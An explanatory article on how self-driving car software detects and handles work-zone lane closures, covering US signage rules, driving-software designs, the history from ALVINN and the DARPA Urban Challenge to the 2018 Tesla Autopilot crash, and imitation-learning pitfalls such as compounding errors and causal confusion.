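# Lane closures, merges and sudden road-layout changes in self-driving systems

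## How a lane closure is marked and how a self-driving system reads the road

A car is travelling at 65 mph (105 km/h) in the right-hand lane of a freeway at night when a line of orange cones comes into view, slanting across the lane. The painted lines continue straight past the cones, as does the lane on any map that predates the closure. The car has to merge left into traffic before the cones block its lane completely.

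Human drivers handle lane closures, merges and changed road layouts every day and seldom think about it. Self-driving systems, which steer, brake and accelerate by computer using data from cameras, radar and laser scanners (lidar), handle these situations less well than ordinary roads. Engineers build the systems largely from recordings of everyday traffic, in which lanes continue and the lane markings are correct. The systems have trouble where a lane ends, where cones close it, or where a crew has moved it since the road was last surveyed. The problem dates back to the first cars that followed lanes by camera, in the late 1980s. By 2026 it had led to recalls of driverless taxis and a Californian order barring them from freeways.

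Lane drops, lane closures and lane shifts are marked differently. In a lane drop, the lane ends permanently and its traffic must merge, and the signs, painted lines and any up-to-date map all show this. A lane closure bars traffic from a lane for hours or weeks, usually with signs and a line of cones, while the map and often the painted lines stay unchanged. A lane shift keeps every lane open but moves the lanes sideways, sometimes onto the shoulder or across the old centre line, and temporary lines may lie next to remnants of the old ones.

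A ramp closure leaves the main lanes open but blocks the planned route if the navigation software chose that exit or entrance. Some ramps are closed deliberately to manage traffic. FHWA's *Temporary Traffic Control* (2023), the work-zone part of the US Federal Highway Administration's manual of signs and markings, recommends that agencies consider closing entrance ramps to reduce traffic at a busy site. A full closure shuts the whole roadway. FHWA calls the rerouting a detour if it uses existing roads and a diversion if it uses a temporary road around the site. A moving police traffic break has no signs, cones or new paint, so the movement of the police car is the only instruction. An officer drives slowly from side to side across all the lanes with lights flashing, and the traffic behind holds back while a crew ahead clears debris or sets out cones.

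### How US rules mark a closure

The federal Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices (MUTCD) covers every US road open to the public. Some of its provisions are binding ("shall"). Others are recommendations ("should") that an engineer may adapt to the site, so two closures that both follow the manual can look rather different.

The first markings a driver meets before a lane closure are warning signs. On a freeway, FHWA recommends three, placed 1,000, 2,500 and 5,140 feet before the taper. The farthest is nearly a mile from the taper, or 54 seconds of driving at 65 mph. On a slow city street, the recommended spacing is only 100 feet.

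An arrow board usually stands on the shoulder where the taper begins. It is a black panel of yellow lamps that flash an arrow or run a chevron towards the open lane. FHWA permits the arrow only for lane closures on multi-lane roads. When the work is on the shoulder, the board may show only a caution pattern, so the same board can mean either that drivers should change lanes or that they should stay in their lane.

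Then comes the taper, the slanting line of cones or barrels that moves traffic out of the closing lane. Its minimum length L, in feet, depends on the width W of the lane in feet and on a speed S in mph, for which the engineer may take the posted limit, the off-peak speed of traffic before the work began, or the speed expected during it:

L = W × S, at 45 mph and above

L = W × S² / 60, at 40 mph and below

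For a 12-foot lane at 65 mph, L is 12 × 65 = 780 feet (238 m), which a car at that speed covers in about 8 seconds. At 25 mph, L is 12 × 625 / 60 = 125 feet, which a car covers in about 3.4 seconds. Beyond the taper, the cones run parallel to the traffic, past an optional empty buffer and then the work area. A taper of 50 to 100 feet may show drivers where the lane reopens, and an END ROAD WORK sign may mark the end of the zone.

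FHWA recommends a maximum cone spacing, in feet, equal to the speed limit in mph within the taper and twice that along the closed stretch. The table gives the figures for a 12-foot lane.

| Speed | Minimum taper | Time to drive it | Maximum cone gap in the taper | Maximum cone gap beyond it | Stopping distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 125 ft | 3.4 s | 25 ft | 50 ft | 155 ft |
| 40 mph | 320 ft | 5.5 s | 40 ft | 80 ft | 305 ft |
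| 45 mph | 540 ft | 8.2 s | 45 ft | 90 ft | 360 ft |
| 65 mph | 780 ft | 8.2 s | 65 ft | 130 ft | 645 ft |

At 45 mph and above, the time taken to drive the length of the taper is the same at every speed, because the taper's length increases in proportion to the speed. At the maximum spacing, such a taper has 13 cones, each one foot further across the lane than the one before.

A line of cones does not physically stop a car. FHWA requires cones to be made of a material that won't damage a vehicle that hits them, and on a 65 mph road each gap in the taper has room for about four ordinary cars nose to tail. A car that drives straight on will knock over several cones, but one that swerves or is creeping along in a queue can pass between two without touching either. Along the closed stretch, it need only drift sideways by its own width. Drivers stay out because, by convention, they treat the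 row of cones as an edge. A system that checks only for free space ahead will find plenty between the cones. Waymo's driverless taxis have entered closed freeway lanes through such gaps, as a later section describes. Even the heavier barricades that FHWA recommends for closing a road, with striped rails at least four feet wide, usually leave an opening where residents still need access.

Painted lane markings often conflict with the cones. FHWA recommends that crews remove or cover signs and markings that conflict with the temporary path, but for brief or moving work it lets them stay visible if other devices emphasise the right path. When the paint and the cones conflict, a human driver follows the cones. California's transport department, Caltrans, warned in its *California MUTCD 2026 Edition (DRAFT)* (2024) that half-removed lines and the scars they leave in the road surface can cause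 driving automation to position the vehicle wrongly.

These figures are current. FHWA put the 11th edition of the manual into effect on January 18, 2024, and gave the states two years to adopt it. A final rule in the Federal Register (2026) introduced Revision 1 on March 5, 2026, but none of the technical corrections listed in FHWA's *MUTCD 11th Edition, Revision 1 Supplemental Summary of Changes* changes taper lengths or cone spacing. States may still differ on details. Caltrans (2026) repeats the federal spacing and adds a table of its own maximums. The Washington Administrative Code's *Tapers* (2011) set cone spacing at 40 feet in the taper and 80 feet beyond it for roads of 50 to 70 mph, so cones there could be less than two-thirds as far apart as the federal spacing for 65 mph.

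This variety matters more to software than to people. Wisconsin DOT, the state's transport department, notes in its edition of the manual that the effectiveness of automation depends on how uniformly agencies apply signs and markings. For agencies that want to help automated vehicles, Caltrans' *Provisions for Traffic Control Devices* (2026) recommends wider reflective bands or closer cone spacing to aid sensors at night and in bad weather. Because this is only advice, a self-driving system cannot count on any given crew having followed it.

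### Two designs for the driving software

The older design, still in wide use, divides the task among separate modules. Perception turns sensor data into a list of objects and lines, such as cones, trucks and lane edges. Prediction estimates where other road users will be over the next few seconds. Planning then chooses a path and a speed. Engineers train the perception module, and usually the prediction module, on large sets of labelled or recorded examples. Planning has traditionally consisted of hand-written rules and a program that scores candidate paths for safety, legality and comfort, though some developers now train parts of it.

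Many modular systems also store an HD map, a centimetre-scale map of lanes, signs and traffic rules. The software compares sensor data with the map to locate the car, then uses the map for what the sensors cannot detect, such as lane lines hidden by a truck or the shape of the road over a hill. This helps a great deal when the road has not changed, but the map shows the road only as it was at the last survey or update.

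In an end-to-end model, one trained network turns sensor data into a planned path or directly into steering and braking. Developers usually train it by imitation learning, which means showing it what human or expert drivers did and adjusting it until its output resembles theirs. In principle, the network learns everything between the sensors and the path. A conventional route planner normally remains outside the network and supplies instructions such as "turn right at the next junction".

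*WZPlanner* (Sahu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) presents the case for each design in work zones. It describes an earlier modular system that switches explicitly between following the map, the painted lane and the edge of the work zone. Engineers can inspect such a system, explain what it did and correct a rule. But the car drives well only if the software picks the right mode, and nobody can write switching rules for every layout that road crews will create. Sahu and colleagues therefore trained a single network to go from image to path. That network has no rules for engineers to check or correct, so it has to learn how to handle closures from its training examples, where closures may be rare for reasons covered in the section on the 2010s.

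The two are less distinct than their labels suggest. BoundaryFormer, a network built by Sahu and colleagues, outputs lane edges and work-zone edges as curves, along with several possible paths, and an external planner chooses among the paths. An engineer can at least check the curves to see whether the network has placed the edge of the closure where the cones are.

### One closure, step by step

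The car in the right-hand lane at 65 mph has to detect the cones from roughly 645 feet away, which is FHWA's stopping distance and allows for a human driver's reaction time. The manual requires cones at least 28 inches tall on freeways. The real images that Sahu and colleagues use come from a front camera with a resolution of 1,024 by 768 pixels and a narrow field of view, about 17 degrees from top to bottom. At 645 feet, a 28-inch cone is about nine pixels tall in such an image, and its wider reflective band is about two. Both would be smaller in an image from a wide-angle camera with the same resolution. In a modular system, the detector reports an object only when its confidence passes some threshold, so later modules cannot take account of a cone that falls below it. An end-to-end model has no list of detected objects, and it is hard to tell from outside whether the faint pixels influence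 its path. If either system registers the cones only at 300 feet, the car will reach them in 3.1 seconds at its current speed.

After detecting the cones, the software has to join them into one edge and work out which side of it is open, and some grouping methods get this wrong. One earlier method draws the smallest convex outline around a group of cones, like a rubber band stretched around pegs. Sahu and colleagues point out that where cones stand on both sides of an open corridor, this method can put them all into one group. The outline then covers the open space, and the software treats the corridor as blocked. The opposite error is to treat each cone as a separate small obstacle, which makes the gaps look passable. This is more dangerous because the car may drive in among workers, whereas a false blockage makes it stop. An end-to-end model can make either mistake without grouping the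 cones at all. The arrow board should help, but it flashes 25 to 40 times a minute and may be dark for up to half of each cycle, or 1.2 seconds at the slowest rate. A system that judges from single images can therefore capture it while it is unlit.

Suppose the modular system has inferred an edge across the lane. Its HD map still shows the lane as open, and the painted lines match the map. A planner that counts sources will find two for going straight on and one for moving over. But the paint and the map are not independent evidence, because the mapmakers took the lane from the paint. Designers can give fresh sensor data precedence over the map, but then a few stray cones on the shoulder may push the car out of an open lane. An end-to-end model without a map does not face this conflict, though it can learn much the same bias from thousands of hours of training in which following the painted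 lines was correct. It can also receive an outdated instruction. In simulator tests by Sahu and colleagues, every model got a command to go left, right or straight. On a real road with a closed exit, the command "right" would steer the car towards the cones.

Even when the system understands the closure, its planner may find no permitted path, because temporary layouts regularly require moves that ordinary rules forbid. FHWA provides for traffic on the shoulder, a temporary centre line that conflicts with the painted one, and two-way traffic on one side of a divided highway. A planner with a hard rule against crossing a solid line will reject a coned path that crosses one, and can then only stop. End-to-end models have no explicit list of forbidden moves, so they seldom get stuck this way, but nothing in them rules out a path that really is forbidden.

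The final step is the merge. The taper lasts 8 seconds, but a car 6.5 feet wide fits beside the cones for only about the first 360 feet, until they take up 5.5 feet of the lane. To stop by that point from 65 mph, based on FHWA's stopping distance, the car must start braking nearly 290 feet before the first cone. The system therefore has to settle the merge on the approach, among the warning signs, and one that responds to cones but makes no use of signs starts late. In heavy traffic it may have no warning at all, because the queue at a closure can reach back beyond the first sign, according to FHWA. A cautious planner that waits for a larger gap than human drivers leave will stop at the taper with traffic passing at speed. An end-to-end model may copy the way people edge in, if its training data contain enough examples.

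### Who is driving, and where

What such a failure leads to depends on whether a human is watching. SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At Level 2, driver assistance, the system steers and brakes while a human supervises and remains responsible. If it misses the taper, the human should take the wheel, and the outside world may never learn of the error. At Level 4, automated driving, the system does all the driving within set conditions and expects nobody to take over. Waymo's taxis belong here. Such a car must resolve the closure itself or stop somewhere safe, and it may ask for remote assistance, which means staff who advise it from a distance. (At Level 3 the system drives, but a person must take over when it asks.)

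A system's operating domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather and times in which it is approved to drive itself. Work zones are harder to exclude from the domain than freeways, which a company can leave out by drawing a boundary on a map. Planned closures may be missing from the data the company receives, crashes cause unplanned ones, and a car that is supposed to stay out of work zones must first detect that it is approaching one.

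### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

Developers can test a driving model in two ways, and lane closures bring out the difference. In an open-loop test, they play the model a recording of a human drive, let it plan a path at each moment, and measure the distance between that path and the one the human took. The test needs few resources and uses real scenes, but the model never controls the car. In a one-minute recording, for example, the human might spend 8 seconds merging at a taper. A model that always plans to go straight will be wrong during those 8 seconds but roughly right for the other 52, because each new frame starts from the human's position, which after the merge is safely in the open lane. The model's average error may therefore look acceptable.

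In a closed-loop test, the model drives on a track, on the road or in a simulator, and its actions change what it meets next. If it drives into the cones, it has to deal with what follows. Sahu and colleagues built 76 work-zone layouts in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and ran each in clear weather, fog and storm, for a total of 228 test routes. Simulated cones, headlights and drivers only approximate real ones.

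Closed-loop simulator results usually come as a driving score, which is the share of the route the car completes multiplied by a penalty factor for each infraction. At a closure, a car that hits a cone can score higher than one that stops. If the factor for hitting an object is 0.65, a car that hits one cone and finishes the route scores 65 out of 100, while a car that stops in front of the taper, halfway along the route, and never finds a gap scores 50.

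## 1988 to 2018: following painted lines and stored maps

A program that follows a road needs a description of what a road looks like. In the 1980s, programmers usually wrote that description by hand. In Germany, the engineers Dickmanns and Zapp picked features such as painted lines and built hardware and software to track them. Their vehicle reached 60 mph on the autobahn. At Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, Dean Pomerleau tried to get the computer to find the useful features itself.

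### ALVINN: steering learned from pictures

Pomerleau's *ALVINN* (1988) described a small neural network that steered Navlab, a Chevrolet van full of computers. The network took in a camera image of 30 by 32 cells, a coarser image from a laser range finder, and one number recording whether the road had just been lighter or darker than its surroundings. These 1,217 inputs fed 29 intermediate units, which fed 45 output units, each standing for a steering direction between sharp left and sharp right. The network was trained to choose the curve that would bring the van to the centre of the road 7 metres ahead. The van steered in the direction of the most active output unit. No output stood for slowing down or stopping, so the network produced a steering direction even when the image showed no usable road.

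Pomerleau trained the network on 1,200 simulated road images. On new simulated images, it came within two steering units of the correct answer about 90% of the time. It then drove the van along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus at half a metre per second. The university's best hand-programmed system drove the same course about as accurately and twice as fast, but it had taken months to develop, while the network had trained for half an hour.

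The features the network learned depended on the roads in its training set. Its intermediate units learned to respond to whole road shapes when the roads all had the same width, but a typical unit responded to one edge of the road when the widths varied. Pomerleau considered this the main advantage of the method, because the network learned which features mattered from the data instead of relying on a programmer to choose them. It also means that the network does not learn to steer by a cue missing from the training images, such as a line of cones. Even the laser had little influence on the steering, and the van drove no worse when Pomerleau replaced the laser's readings with a constant image of an obstacle-free scene.

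The network failed most clearly at forks in the road. It could activate two widely separated steering directions at once, one for each branch, and the van's steering swung back and forth between them.

In a later paper, *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau described a second kind of failure. A network trained on simulated roads that curved less than the test road became confused at a sharp bend. He therefore switched to training on real images while a person drove, which took about five minutes at 4 mph. But a competent driver stays near the centre of the road and never demonstrates how to get back to it, so small errors can build up. To address this, Pomerleau shifted each camera image sideways in software, seven times to the left and seven to the right in steps of 25 centimetres, and corrected the steering command for each shifted view.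 Every corrected command led back to the centre of the same road, which helps on an ordinary road, but at a lane closure the driver has to leave the centre of the lane and not return.

A long straight stretch also caused trouble, because it filled the training set with nearly identical images until the network lost what it had learned about curves. Pomerleau kept a store of 200 images and replaced 15 at a time, including the ten that the network already handled best. With these measures, separate networks learned to drive on a dirt track, a bicycle path, a suburban street and a lined two-lane highway, at up to the van's top speed of 20 mph. Runs lasted up to half a mile and stopped at the end of the road or at a difficult intersection. In the network trained on the highway, the intermediate units had become detectors for the yellow centre line and the white edge line, much the same features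 that Dickmanns and Zapp had chosen by hand.

### Blocked roads in the 2007 Urban Challenge

Pomerleau planned to add a map so that the van could choose a branch at a fork. By 2007 every entrant in the DARPA Urban Challenge had one. DARPA, the US defence research agency, held this race for driverless vehicles in a mock town on November 3. *Junior* (Montemerlo, Becker and colleagues, 2008) describes how the agency supplied a digital file of the lanes, lane markings, stop signs and parking lots, plus an aerial image that teams could use to improve the file beforehand. Of the 89 registered teams, 11 reached the final. Boss, a Chevrolet Tahoe from Carnegie Mellon, General Motors and partners, won. Junior, a Volkswagen from Stanford University, came second.

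Stored maps made a new kind of failure possible, since a road on the map might be impassable. *Autonomous Driving in Urban Environments* (Urmson, Anhalt and colleagues, 2008) describes how Boss handled blocked roads. Its route planner stored the town as a network of points joined by lanes. It scored each lane by the time, distance and difficulty of driving it, and always took the route with the lowest total score to the next checkpoint. The software also built a separate map of obstacles from laser and radar data. If obstacles appeared to stretch right across the road for about 5 seconds, the software declared a blockage, and it ignored anything briefer as sensor noise.

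The planner then gave the blocked stretch a heavy penalty, added places before and after it where Boss could make a U-turn, and recalculated the route. Sometimes the direct check missed an arrangement of obstacles that left Boss without a usable path, and the driving software could then add a "virtual" blockage, which had the same effect on the route. Later observations could not clear a virtual blockage because no physical barrier had been observed, so the software deleted all virtual blockages each time Boss reached a checkpoint.

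A blocked road may reopen, and Boss had to go back and look at some point. Urmson and colleagues let the penalty shrink with time:

c = p × 2^(−a/h)

Here c is the current penalty, p the penalty when Boss last saw the blockage, a the time since then, and h the half-life. If p is 10 minutes of driving, h is also 10 minutes, and the detour takes 2 minutes longer than the blocked road normally would, Boss will choose the blocked road again once c falls below 2 minutes, which happens after about 23 minutes. If the road is still closed, Boss has wasted a trip, and the cycle starts again. Urmson and colleagues acknowledged this weakness and suggested lengthening the half-life after each fruitless visit.

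Several features of the race made this workable. The rules listed U-turns at completely blocked roads among the required manoeuvres, so every team could prepare for them. Speeds stayed at or below 30 mph, so a vehicle that stopped to plan lost time but was unlikely to be hit from behind at freeway speed. The supplied map covered the whole course and was no older than the event.

A freeway lane closure differs on each point and also falls outside Boss's definition of a blockage, because traffic can still pass beside the cones. Turning around is also not an option on a one-way carriageway. On one-way roads, Boss added no U-turns and fell back on an error-recovery mode that used its parking-lot planner.

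### When the map and the road disagree

To use a stored map, a car needs its position on the map. Junior's satellite and inertial equipment was usually accurate to within a metre, and the map also had errors. In a 12-foot (3.7-metre) lane, a car 6.5 feet wide has only 84 centimetres to spare on each side, so a metre of error can put it over the line.

Montemerlo and colleagues therefore had Junior work out its sideways position from the road. Lasers pointed at the ground detected the painted lines by measuring how strongly the surface reflected, and other readings showed the kerbs. The software considered many possible sideways offsets between the car's estimated position and the map, and raised the probability of those that matched the observed lines and kerbs to the mapped ones. Localisation against an HD map uses the same idea with a more detailed map.

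The method finds the best fit between map and road but doesn't check whether the map is right. Suppose a crew has moved every lane three feet to the left. A three-foot offset makes the lines match again, and the car follows the new lanes without any sign that the road has changed. This outcome is lucky, because a kerb or barrier that stayed in place would pull the estimate back towards the old position. If the crew has instead closed one lane and left the old lines in place, the map still fits the lines very well but wrongly shows the closed lane as open.

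When the sensors don't match the stored map, the software has to determine whether the sensors erred or the road changed. One reading is rarely enough to tell. Suppose, for example, that one stretch of road in 1,000 has changed since the survey, and that the sensors report a mismatch on 99% of changed stretches and 1% of unchanged ones. Among 100,000 stretches there will be 99 true alarms and 999 false ones, so an alarm is right only 9% of the time. A second, independent alarm on the same stretch raises that to 91%.

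Both race cars relied on this kind of repetition. Boss waited 5 seconds, and Junior's obstacle map discounted anything that appeared in only a few measurements. Repetition helps less than the arithmetic suggests because successive readings are seldom independent. Low sun or a wet road, for example, can produce the same error in every frame. A car at 65 mph also covers 477 feet during a 5-second wait, nearly three-quarters of its stopping distance. Distant cones that return only a few laser points look much like the noise the filter is meant to remove.

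A car that dismisses a real layout change as a sensor error drives into the closure. If it instead takes a sensor error for a real change, it brakes or swerves on an open road, and the danger comes from the traffic behind. In the Urban Challenge, a false blockage led only to a detour. On a freeway both mistakes are serious, and adjusting the detection threshold to make one less frequent makes the other more frequent.

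A car can make the choice easier by slowing down, which gives it time to take more readings. Google's test cars did this in the 2010s, according to a Gizmodo article that drew on a report from MIT. They could recognise a temporary stop sign missing from the map, but an unmapped four-way stop put them into their slowest and most cautious mode. Google argued that missing a sign would still be safe, because the cars always watched for traffic, pedestrians and other obstacles. That argument is reasonable at a junction, where the sensors can detect the road users who pose the danger, but weaker in a closed lane, which may be empty for hundreds of feet before the work. Chris Urmson, who had moved from Boss to Google's project, conceded, "I could construct a construction zone that could befuddle the car".

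### Reading the signs of a work zone

Two members of the Boss team, Young-Woo Seo of Carnegie Mellon and Wende Zhang of General Motors, worked on detecting work zones directly. *Recognizing Temporary Changes on Highways for Reliable Autonomous Driving* (Seo, Wettergreen and Zhang, 2012) describes software that searched camera video for work-zone signs, classified each one, and inferred from the sequence where the zone began and ended and what had changed for drivers inside it. The researchers expected the classifier to misread some signs, which would cause the software to misjudge the road layout, so they combined its decisions over repeated sightings of signs.

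A detector that missed one sign in ten at random would miss all three signs before a freeway closure only once in 1,000 closures. But a dirty lens, heavy rain or a truck in the next lane can hide all three, which removes most of the benefit of having three signs.

Lee, Seo and colleagues (2013), in *Kernel-Based Traffic Sign Tracking to Improve Highway Workzone Recognition*, reported that carrying a classifier's confidence forward between frames had improved the results but did not scale easily to some real conditions. They added tracking, which used a detected sign's appearance to narrow the search in the next frame. This reduced both missed signs and false detections.

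The fullest version came from Seo, Lee and colleagues (2015), in *Recognition of Highway Workzones for Reliable Autonomous Driving*. They tested it on highway video recorded in various kinds of weather, and used a mock work zone to evaluate whether its output could help keep a self-driving car safe. According to the abstract on Carnegie Mellon's site, the method identified the boundaries of work zones "perfectly". The version on Seo's website uses "reliably", a safer word for a result from a limited set of recordings. According to both versions, the method detected only "a majority" of changes inside the zone. The result is much weaker on this harder task, which is also more important because a car that detects the work zone but misses the lane closure can still drive into the cones.

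Signs announce a closure, but drivers also need the cones to see where its edge runs, and short or unplanned closures may have few signs or none. *Robust Detection of Highway Work Zones*, from another Carnegie Mellon project, also covered the objects that mark a closure. It reported that sites used cones, barrels and rectangular signs in any combination, and that these objects differed in material, size, shape and wear. A hand-written description of a cone would miss many of them, so the team trained its detectors on examples. It used related methods to find the lane boundaries and the signs of an approaching zone.

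As late as 2021, in *Work Zone Detection for Autonomous Vehicles*, Shi and Rajkumar called work-zone detection relatively unexplored and blamed a lack of standard definitions and data. They had to add work-zone labels to an existing set of driving recordings before testing.

Marshall (2017), in *Why Self-Driving Cars Can't Even with Construction Zones*, reported for Wired that Google and the parts supplier Delphi, which were both testing cars on public roads, named construction as a common reason for test drivers to take the wheel. These takeovers show where engineers or their software lacked confidence, but not how often the car would have crashed without them.

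The industry hoped, in part, for better lane markings. Fortune (2016) reported that the Transportation Research Board, which advises the US government, planned to recommend standard lane markings for machine vision by 2017. Several carmakers expected to sell cars with some form of automated highway driving by then. Clearer markings would help these cars on most roads, but at a closure where the old lines still run straight on, clearer markings would make the wrong path easier to follow.

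### The Mountain View crash

On the morning of March 23, 2018, a Tesla Model X hit the end of a concrete barrier on US Highway 101 in Mountain View, California, at 70.8 mph. Its 38-year-old driver died. Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 driver-assistance system, was steering and controlling the speed. The crash happened at a permanent split in the road, not a work zone, but it is relevant here because the car appears to have followed two painted lines that did not mark a lane.

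The US National Transportation Safety Board's report *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) describes the highway split. The far-left lane leaves for State Route 85, and the next lane, which the Tesla was using, continues along the highway. Between them is the gore, a paved triangle closed to traffic, which is 630 feet long and widens to about 17.5 feet at the barrier. A white line marked each side of the gore, with no markings in between. The right-hand line, which was also the left edge of the Tesla's lane, had worn faint along the first half of the gore, and the left-hand line was easier to see.

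The Tesla was following another car at about 65 mph. Autopilot steered left, towards the gore, 5.9 seconds and 560 feet before impact. Two seconds later the Tesla was fully inside the gore. The car it had been following had stayed in the lane and was no longer in front, so Autopilot accelerated from 61.9 mph towards the 75 mph the driver had set. According to GlobalSpec's *Tesla crash*, a trade-press account of the Board's findings, about 3.5 seconds before impact the system again detected a right-hand line with high confidence and was tracking the lines on both sides of the gore. If the gore widened evenly, those lines were 12 feet apart, the width of an ordinary lane, about 200 feet before the barrier.

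NTSB investigators could not establish exactly why the car steered left. Tesla's engineers thought the software had briefly lost its prediction of the lane, had picked up the stronger line on the far side of the gore, or both. The sun was low and slightly to the left of the camera's view, but its effect on the camera is uncertain. A person could easily see the lines. The investigators did not blame the lack of stripes inside the gore. Tesla told them stripes would have made no difference to the software then in the car.

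No other system intervened. The collision warning and automatic braking were designed to detect vehicles and did not react to the barrier or the crash cushion in front of it. Another car had crushed the cushion 11 days earlier, and Caltrans had not yet replaced it. A Caltrans crew had put out cones and a plastic barricade, which had fallen over by that morning.

The driver did not brake or steer. A game was open on his phone, and the car had detected no force from his hands on the wheel in the last six seconds. Under the conditions of that drive, Autopilot gave its first visual warning only after three minutes without such force. Four days earlier, the driver had written to a friend that Autopilot "almost led me to hit the median again this morning". Data from the car show two similar swerves to the left, apparently near the same gore, on February 27 and March 19. Both times he had his hands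 on the wheel and corrected the steering within two seconds.

The Board determined that the probable cause was Autopilot steering the car into the gore because of the system's limitations, and the driver's failure to respond. It attributed his failure to distraction, probably by the game, and to overreliance on Autopilot. It named Tesla's ineffective monitoring of the driver's attention as a contributing factor. The damaged cushion made his injuries worse, and he would most likely have survived if it had been working. The Board blamed the cushion's condition on the California Highway Patrol's failure to report the damage and on Caltrans's slow repairs.

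Human drivers also had trouble at this spot. Vehicles had struck the cushion at least five times in the three years before the crash, and one struck it again two months later, so the record does not show that software was worse than human drivers there. The crash showed that software that follows lines can mistake two lines a plausible distance apart for a lane, whatever lies between them further on. In June 2018 Tesla added an immediate warning for drivers with no hands on the wheel when the software detected unusual lane lines. The Board could not determine whether that or the other software changes would have prevented the crash.

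## The 2010s: what a system misses when it learns from ordinary driving

In the 2010s researchers returned to Pomerleau's method of training a network to copy a driver, with far larger networks and far more recordings. The networks learned to hold a lane and stop at lights, but they failed in situations that the recordings seldom showed. Four causes of these failures matter at lane closures. First, closures are so rare in the recordings that they have little effect on training. Second, small steering errors add up until the car is somewhere no recorded driver went. Third, a network can learn to react to something that accompanies the right action but isn't the reason for it. Fourth, recordings of competent drivers rarely show how to get out of the wrong lane. Each problem has a different remedy, so a developer can fix one and still have the other three.

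### Rare cases in an average

Training adjusts a network to reduce its average error over all recorded frames. Take an invented example in which lane closures make up 0.05% of the frames. The error is 0.01 on an ordinary frame and 0.5 on a closure frame, which is 50 times as high. The average is then

0.9995 × 0.01 + 0.0005 × 0.5 = 0.010245

Closures account for 0.00025 of this, or 2.4%, so learning to handle every closure perfectly would reduce the network's average error by that much. The network could get the same reduction by learning nothing about closures and cutting its error on ordinary roads by 2.5%. Training usually improves ordinary driving first, because ordinary frames are plentiful and much alike, and an engineer who watches only the average can't tell which kind of driving has improved.

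Recording more of the same traffic leaves the 2.4% unchanged. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) argued that it can even make driving worse, because the variety of a driving data set grows more slowly than the number of near-identical scenes. They trained a network in the CARLA simulator and found that it reacted better to cars of common models and colours than to unusual ones. Increasing the training data from 10 to 100 hours cut the share of red lights it ran from 47% to 27% in the town and weather it had trained in, but raised the share from 64% to 78% in a new town with new weather. This is an extreme case of low variety, because all 100 hours came from one simulated town with 2.9 km of road.

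The remedy is to give closures more weight in training or to add new examples of them. In the invented example, if each closure frame counts 40 times, closures make up half of the total error, so they strongly affect what the network learns. But weighting a few closures heavily can lead the network to memorise those sites, or to swerve for any cone on the shoulder. Adding new examples carries less of that risk. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Zheng and colleagues, who found that adding rare scenarios to the training data worked better than adding randomly chosen ones. Researchers have since collected work-zone data sets, which a later section describes.

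### Small errors that add up

Pomerleau had already found that small steering errors can build up. Each one puts the car where the network has less training to draw on, which makes the next error more likely. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out how bad it can get:

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

Here π is the learned policy, the rule that turns each observation into an action, and π* is the expert's policy. T is the number of decisions in the drive. J is the expected total cost over those decisions, where each step has a cost between 0 and 1. For instance, the cost might be 1 whenever the car is outside its proper path. ε is the probability that the learned policy picks a different action from the expert's, measured in situations the expert encountered.

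The limit grows with the square of T because each of T steps carries a chance ε of a mistake, and in the worst case a mistake spoils all the remaining steps, of which there are at most T. Suppose a model makes ten decisions a second and differs from the expert once in 10,000 decisions. Over the 8 seconds of a freeway taper, T is 80 and the expected time off course is at most 0.64 of a step. Over a minute, T is 600 and the limit is 36 steps, or 3.6 seconds, which is 56 times as high for a drive 7.5 times as long. If each mistake affected only the step on which it happened, the expected time off course over that minute would be 0.06 of a step.

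This is an upper limit, and most drives stay far below it. But Ross and colleagues note that some tasks show quadratic growth, so nobody can prove a better general guarantee for plain imitation.

Their remedy, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), collects the expert's advice in the places where the learner goes wrong:

1. Train a policy on recordings of the expert.
2. Let that policy drive, and record the situations it gets into.
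3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, retrain, and repeat from step 2.

After enough rounds, at least one of the resulting policies satisfies

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε_N + a constant

The number ε_N is the lowest average error that any single policy could reach on the situations from all N rounds. It may be larger than ε, because recoveries are harder to copy than normal driving. The number u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If u stays small, the extra cost grows in proportion to T instead of T².

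Whether u is small depends on the road. A person who takes over a car that has drifted 20 centimetres within its lane corrects it in a second or so, but one who takes over after the car has missed the last gap before the cones may have to stop and wait. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that in the worst case u grows with T, and then DAgger's guarantee is no better than that of plain imitation. Their proof also assumes a strongly convex training loss, which deep networks do not have.

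DAgger was tested on a racing game whose track floats in space, so that a badly steered kart falls off. Each round added one lap of data, about 1,000 examples. Plain imitation did not improve as the expert drove more laps, because the laps were nearly all alike and none showed a recovery. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after 5 rounds and never after 15.

In a second game, Super Mario Bros., the imitating program often got stuck against an obstacle. The expert always jumped from some distance away, so the recordings had no examples of what to do right next to an obstacle. A car that learned from ordinary driving has much the same problem when it has stopped with its bumper at the cones.

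DAgger has a drawback on public roads because step 2 requires letting a half-trained policy drive towards a closure. A developer can do this in a simulator, or on the road with a safety driver who takes over early, but an early takeover keeps the worst positions out of the training data.

### Cues that only accompany the action

A network trained on recordings learns which observations go together with which actions, but not which observations caused the driver to act. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a camera view that includes a dashboard light, which comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts braking almost perfectly in the recordings, so a network that relies on it will score well on them but fail to brake on the road, because the light comes on only after braking starts.

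To test the effect, de Haan and colleagues gave programs extra information that should have been harmless. They printed the player's previous action as a small number in the corner of the screen in three Atari games, and added the same information to two standard control tasks. Programs trained with it either needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as those trained without it, or never did. In the table-tennis game Pong, the program with the extra number was better at predicting the expert's moves in recordings it hadn't been trained on, but scored lower when it played.

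In an experiment by Wang and colleagues, two identical networks learned to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, one with a record of the car's past positions and one without. The network with the record had the lower error on recordings (0.834 against 0.989), but when it drove, it covered about half the distance (145 against 269) and needed more interventions (2.9 against 1.3). It also had more collisions (6.5 against 3.4), though these counts varied so widely between runs that the difference is less certain.

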